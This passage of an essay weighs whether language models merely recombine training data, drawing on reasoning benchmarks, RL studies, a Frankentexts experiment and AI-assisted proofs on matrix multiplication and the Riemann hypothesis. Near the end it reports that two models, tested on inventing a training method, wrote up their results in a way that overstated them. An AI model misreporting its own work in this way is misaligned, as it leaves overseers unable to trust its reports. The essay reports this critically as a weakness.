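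The remaining claim is that models are less reliable on unfamiliar forms than on familiar ones with the same logic, and the difference can be large even in 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws and 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt version may also be harder, and there is no human score for comparison, but anyone who had relied on the 100% would have badly overestimated the model. It is therefore sensible to test a model on new cases before trusting it with them.

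These tests leave a second claim unrefuted because they don't measure whether a system can produce an idea that is new to everyone. Every ARC game has a solution that its designers know, and the player finds out quickly whether a guess was right, so a system could master all of the games without producing such an idea. The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas and not just the application of known ones.

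## What recombination can and cannot produce

Suppose a language model only recombines pieces of its training data. The size of those pieces determines what it cannot write. A model that recombines whole paragraphs can never write a new sentence, while one that recombines single letters could in principle write any book.

Recombining a fixed set of pieces rules out little when the pieces are small, as computer programs show. A processor can carry out only the instructions on a fixed list, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program if a number is zero. In theory, any program could be written with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Every chess engine and every language model is a long arrangement of simple instructions. Programmers have kept inventing new things since the 1950s, even though the instructions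 are old.

The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with their length. A mathematician who knows 1,000 steps can build 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, chains of five. Looking through them at one per second would take about 32 million years, and nearly all of them are useless. Even if every step is in a textbook, the right chain isn't, and picking it out takes about 50 bits of information (log₂ 10¹⁵). Saying that someone "only" recombined known steps leaves out how they chose them.

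But the number of possible combinations is no evidence that a model will choose well among them. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", a library contains every possible book of a certain length, and the librarians despair because they can't find the ones that make sense.

Recombination, however clever, cannot reveal some facts. For example, a system cannot learn how much rain fell in Lagos this morning by rearranging old weather reports. It needs to measure the rain or have access to someone else's measurement. People have the same limit, and a model that can run experiments or search the web can get past it the same way they do.

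### Words, skills, ideas and concepts

Almost any sentence is a new combination of words, so producing one shows little about a model's abilities. Combining skills, such as arguing a point while keeping to a metre, is harder. Combining ideas from distant subjects can be a major achievement. For example, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and thought the limit was about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. Physics World reports that an OpenAI model found a higher bound by applying algebraic number theory to what looks like a question of elementary geometry. The number theorist Arul Shankar said the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas", though the quotation comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

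Mathematicians define new concepts in terms of old ones, though forming a new concept seems different from all of these. For example, a group is a set with an operation that obeys three laws, each familiar from ordinary arithmetic. The concept was valuable because it made so many arguments shorter.

A good definition can make a proof much easier to find. As a rough calculation, suppose a definition packs a useful chain of five steps into one, and a proof consists of five such chains. The proof shrinks from 25 steps to five, and the number of candidate proofs to search falls from 10⁷⁵ to about 10¹⁵. The definition makes nothing new provable, but it turns a hopeless search into a possible one. Forming a concept can therefore be a kind of recombination too. The hard part is seeing which of the countless possible definitions is worth having, and a sceptic may reasonably doubt that models can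 do that.

### A collage and a pencil

In 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who pictures a model as a database of templates, conceded much to the opposing view. He argued that language models have progressed by collecting more template problems, so the closest template is more like the actual problem. The models have also become better at filling in the details. On his account, extra thinking time lets a model work out the problem's structure and find a more detailed fit.

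Ruthenis thinks that people may begin with a stored template but then, unlike language models, build a fresh abstract model of the problem and keep correcting it until it matches almost perfectly. He believes this makes people more reliable, keeps them on track during long tasks, and lets them come up with truly new things.

Ruthenis compared the two methods to colouring the area inside a curve with a pencil and covering it with paper shapes cut out in advance. With enough shapes, the collage can match the curve as closely as we like, but it needs far more of them as the curve gets more complicated. He concluded that the template method is extremely inefficient, perhaps so inefficient that it stalls at around the level of GPT-4.

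Someone replied to Ruthenis that models probably learn more general templates as well. If all the shapes in the collage are squares of one size, halving the uncovered strip along the edge takes about four times as many squares. If large squares can fill the middle and small ones the edge, it takes only about twice as many. So the number of templates a model needs depends on how flexible they are, which Ruthenis's argument doesn't establish.

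Models have advanced past GPT-4's level, where Ruthenis suggested they might stall. GPT-4 solved almost none of the planning problems with renamed actions, while o1-preview solved about half. Current models have also learned games without instructions and helped prove famous conjectures. Ruthenis hedged his forecast with "perhaps", and he was right that the method is inefficient, since models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But if they still work by matching templates, that inefficiency has not stopped them where he suggested it might. If they now build new models of problems, as GPT-6 Astra's notes on its games suggest, his contrast with people no longer holds.

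### Experiments on combining skills

Skill-Mix (2023), by Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, was an early test of recombination. A few language skills and one topic are drawn at random from lists of about 100 each, and the model must write a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. In one task, the topic was duelling and the skills were metaphor, self-serving bias, statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who compares the certainty of victory to that of a falling object reaching the ground, and who would blame any defeat on the uneven battlefield.

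There are about 75 million ways to choose five skills from 100, and 7.5 billion with a choice of 100 topics. If each skill and the topic appeared independently in 1% of short passages, all six would appear together in about one passage in a trillion, so a model would rarely have an example to copy. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which Yu and colleagues took as a sign that it combined skills in ways it had not seen in training. Their reasoning seems sound, although language models did most of the grading. But a writer can often work in the required skills one clause at a time, so the test is easier than the number of combinations suggests.

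Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to combine operations that depend on each other. They first taught it invented functions on strings of letters, each with a meaningless name. For example, suppose g doubles the last letter of a word and f reverses the word. Then f(g("cat")) is "ttac", and a model that applies the functions in the wrong order gets "tacc". They then hid the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that combined two functions.

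The model got better at combining three or more functions, although it had practised combining only two. Neither practice on single functions nor supervised training on correct solutions to the two-function problems had this effect. The ability also carried over to an arithmetic puzzle if the model already knew the basic operations. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues' tiny models had failed on new combinations of familiar operations, so the kind of training seems to matter, as do the model's size and earlier training.

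Yuan and colleagues' problems specify which functions to apply and in what order. The model learned to carry out a chain of functions, which is necessary for solving hard problems, but it didn't have to find the chain among 10¹⁵ others.

### Whether RL adds abilities

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) doubted that RL teaches models to solve anything they couldn't solve before. They compared base models with versions trained by RL and gave each up to hundreds of tries per problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

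1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An invented example with 100 problems shows why the number of tries matters. On each try, the base model has a 0.01 probability of solving any given problem. The RL version has a 0.9 probability of solving each of 80 problems and never solves the other 20. With one try per problem, the base model solves about one problem and the RL version about 72. With 256 tries per problem, the base model solves about 92 and the RL version 80.

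Yue and colleagues found broadly this pattern. RL versions did better with one try, but base models caught up and often overtook them with many tries. The researchers concluded that RL mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions already within the base model's range, and can narrow that range.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that a base model may get the right answer through bad reasoning. Answers in the American contest AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. When Wen and colleagues counted only answers with correct reasoning, the base model's advantage largely disappeared. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. It solved some kinds of puzzle that its base model failed on every attempt it was allowed.

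Both replies seem right, and they narrow Yue and colleagues' finding to the fairly short RL runs the study examined. Success within many tries is also a flawed test of what a model already has. A base model that would need a billion tries to write a proof contains it in much the same sense as Borges's library does. If RL raises the chance of success on each try to one in ten, it has supplied nearly all of the selection, which is the hard part of recombination.

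### Stories made of other people's sentences

In the fourth century, the Roman poet Ausonius wrote a wedding poem made entirely of lines and half-lines from Virgil. Chau Minh Pham and colleagues gave language models a similar task in *Frankentexts* (2026). A model received a story prompt and about 1,500 fragments of human writing, and had to write a story with about 90% of its text copied word for word from the fragments.

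The researchers judged 81% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories coherent, and all of them followed the prompt. Human readers could still notice sudden changes of tone or grammar where fragments met. If a story uses 20 of the 1,500 fragments, there are more than 10⁶³ ways to choose and order them, and very few would make sense. The model had to find fragments that could follow one another, make their characters and events agree, and write the small amount of text that joined the fragments.

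By any measure of verbatim copying, these stories are far less original than ordinary chatbot output, in which Aerni and colleagues found 7% to 15% copied text. But the plots are new, and assembling them took skill. So a text with a very high rate of copied wording can still contain something new at a higher level, such as its plot.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

Mathematics is a good place to look for new ideas, because mathematicians can compare a proof with what they knew before. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted the AI results known by August into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. The proofs that followed in the autumn are a harder test of this description.

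One recent proof fits the recombination account well. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says experts had expected the general strategy to work. The strategy is to find a numerical solution that is nearly right and repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Nobody had managed to carry it out before.

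The work on matrix multiplication contains more that is new. The usual method of multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices, or grids of numbers, takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applied repeatedly to larger grids, his method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.81 operations. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. By 2026, researchers had lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.371177, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026), and OpenAI then lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25.

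Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a simplified version of OpenAI's proof that makes it possible to see which parts are old. A tensor, here, is a three-way table of numbers that describes a multiplication task. Its value V measures how much matrix multiplication we can extract from it, and its asymptotic rank measures what it costs to compute in bulk. Strassen had developed much of this theory by the late 1980s. A central ingredient of OpenAI's proof is a principle for tensors made of blocks that overlap in one of the three directions but are separate in the other two. Doğan and colleagues write it as

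V(T)^(1/τ) ≥ V(T₁)^(1/τ) + … + V(Tₘ)^(1/τ)

where T₁ to Tₘ are the blocks of T, and τ is a number that we can set to ω/3. In other words, the contributions of the blocks add up even though the blocks share a direction.

To show how strong the principle is, Doğan and colleagues apply it to a tensor that Strassen published in 1987. This tensor has cost n + 1 and two blocks, each of which contributes n to the sum. Its value is therefore at least (2n)^(ω/3), and since the value can't exceed the cost, n + 1 ≥ (2n)^(ω/3). With n = 3, this becomes 4 ≥ 6^(ω/3), so ω is at most 3 log 4 / log 6, or about 2.3211. Experts had known this tensor for 39 years, and the new bound is better than every bound they had found with more complicated tensors.

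Getting from there to 2.25 takes a different tensor, which describes the multiplication of polynomials. Pass explains the trick behind it in elementary terms. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and P₃. We compute only two products, A(P₁ − zP₂) and A(P₂ − zP₃), then multiply the second by z and add it to the first. The terms with P₂ cancel, which leaves

AP₁ − z²AP₃

If AP₁ has at most two coefficients, it doesn't overlap with the other term. We can then read it off and work out AP₂ and AP₃ from the two products, so two multiplications give us three results.

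That alone saves nothing, because the polynomials we multiplied were longer than the originals. But in a longer chain, the two surviving terms are further apart, with a gap of zeros between them. The construction puts part of another product into this gap, so c multiplications give c + 2 results. Pass repeats this in many variables at once to get an exponent as close to 9/4 as he likes.

Sums that cancel in this way are familiar to students. The device for keeping the extra product separate from the rest dates from around 1980. The unused gap and the principle about overlapping blocks turned this old material into a record. It is fair to call the proof a recombination, but the same is true of Strassen's method of seven multiplications, which uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

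OpenAI's second proof, released on 24 November, shows that no method can beat an exponent of 9/4. This result is further than the first from anything researchers had. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that earlier lower bounds improved on n² only by a constant factor, as in 2.5n², which doesn't affect the exponent. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

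The proof, which is by contradiction, assumes that some method beats 9/4 and uses that method to compress certain networks that check whether the words in a list are all different. Repeating the compression would eventually make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows. To show that the compression works, the proof assigns each tensor a number that behaves like a distance. The three indices that matrix multiplication shares form a triangle, and the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms inside that triangle, which gives exactly 9/4.

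This notion of price is a good candidate for a new concept, since it turns a question about all possible algorithms into one about a simple shape. Its value depends partly on whether it shortens other proofs. It is too early to judge that value, because at the end of November Maier knew of no public assessment by a specialist.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. It implies that the number of primes up to any point always stays close to the expected number. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and had passed the checks by the next day.

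According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the argument consists of one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate bounds certain sums over primes by slightly more than √x throughout arbitrarily late ranges of x. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums above this bound somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero can exist. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

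The hard estimate builds on a method Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler version of the problem. To limit the number N of points on a curve, Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated m times at every point. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so mN ≤ D and N is at most D/m. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to repeated zeros. Alpöge and Claude got a similar effect by applying a succession of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another.

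Alpöge found one of Claude's suggestions especially astonishing. For sums over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, which means about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. The operation was old, but making the number of lifts grow with X was a bold idea that someone working by hand would have had little reason to try.

The proof is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. Alpöge had spent years learning the tools he thought the problem might need, and he brought the plan of combining two ideas from a simpler setting, one of which was itself new. He also writes, in a line quoted by McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A smaller result separates the model's contribution from the human's more clearly. Nature (2026) reports that Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem with a strategy that surprised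 specialists. Price has no formal training in mathematics, so the strategy is very unlikely to have come from him.

Mathematicians have only begun to work out how much of the Riemann proof is new. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of recent work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of its links joined steps in different fields. Both figures were higher than for any of the other four proofs, which included one of Fermat's Last Theorem. The numbers are rough because Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, largely by file name.

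Zador also recalls that in March Tao said a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. So far, the proof appears to contain no new type of mathematics, so it better supports the second possibility. In October, five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Tao still thought the problem was beyond current AI. He had a good sense of what kind of idea the proof would need but underestimated how soon an AI could help find one.

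Shorter versions are already appearing. In early December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a brief derivation that builds on a simplification by Sernau and an exposition by Rubinstein, but it omits the proof of one arithmetic bound. A short proof of that bound would make it much easier to see which ideas are new.

Some critics object that the proof brings no understanding. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible to people and give them insight, and that AI's proofs have not done so. Mathematicians do care about this understanding and don't yet have it. But its absence is no evidence that the proof lacks new ideas, since an argument made entirely of familiar moves would probably have been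 easier to follow.

### Search with a checker

In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) borrows Daniel Litt's image of Alpöge finding a book in the Library of Babel and taking it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a reader's criticism that the wording makes the achievement sound passive. The image still raises the possibility that the model contributes little. A computer can check each step of a Lean proof, so the novelty may come from trying a great many arguments and keeping the one that works.

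Zador takes a view like this when he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of moves. In making this comparison, he underrates the difficulty of choosing which steps to try. A computer that checks a million chains a second would need about 32 years to check the 10¹⁵ chains of five steps. If a model narrows the choice to 10 plausible steps at each point, only 100,000 chains remain, which the computer can check in a tenth of a second. For a proof of 100 steps, however, even 10 options per step leave 10¹⁰⁰ chains, too many for any computer to search.

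A checker helps with a long solution only if the model is already right at almost every step. A model that picks the right step 95% of the time gets through 100 steps without a mistake in about 0.6% of attempts. It needs around 170 attempts on average to succeed once, and without a checker nobody would know which attempt to believe.

Yates's comparison with the program AlphaGo is better. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that commentators at first took for a mistake. A network trained on human games put the chance of a person playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo was built partly on imitating people, but it used search to find that the move was strong.

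Search contributes more in some cases than in others. In AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, a language model writes and revises programs, and an automatic test scores them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 and matched them on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months of work. We would expect gradual improvement like this from a search that keeps whatever scores a little higher.

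In August Claude worked on the proportion of the zeta function's zeros that must lie on the critical line. According to Anthropic, earlier mathematicians had gradually raised the proven minimum to 41.6%. Claude raised it to 67.2%, but only after all 650 ideas from its first round had failed. That many failures would discourage most people, but a model can keep trying because each attempt takes little compute.

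Premise 3 still fails, because capability includes what a system can do with time and tools. Mathematicians also try ideas that fail, write things down and rely on others to find their mistakes. But the objection limits how far we can generalise from mathematics. A proof checker can determine definitively, with little time or computation, whether a proof is valid. No program can do the same for a novel or a political theory, so we can't assume that models will be as inventive there.

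### An invention that models failed to make

AI researchers can test a new way of training models, but each test costs money, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

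A sceptic should expect this kind of failure. The models must have learned many existing training methods, and they had a way to test new combinations, but they didn't find a good one. They also misjudged what they had found, which is a serious weakness when there is no exact checker to correct them. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already learned about the human method, so their results provide little evidence about invention.

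The comparison was hard, though, because the target was a method that had already succeeded, and researchers try many methods that fail for each one that works. A typical researcher with the same budget might well have failed too. The test also covers only one invention and two models, from a year in which models improved quickly. It is good evidence that mid-2026 models could not reliably invent training methods, even though models of the same period were producing new mathematics. It doesn't show that recombination held them back, since the human method may itself be a new combination of known techniques.
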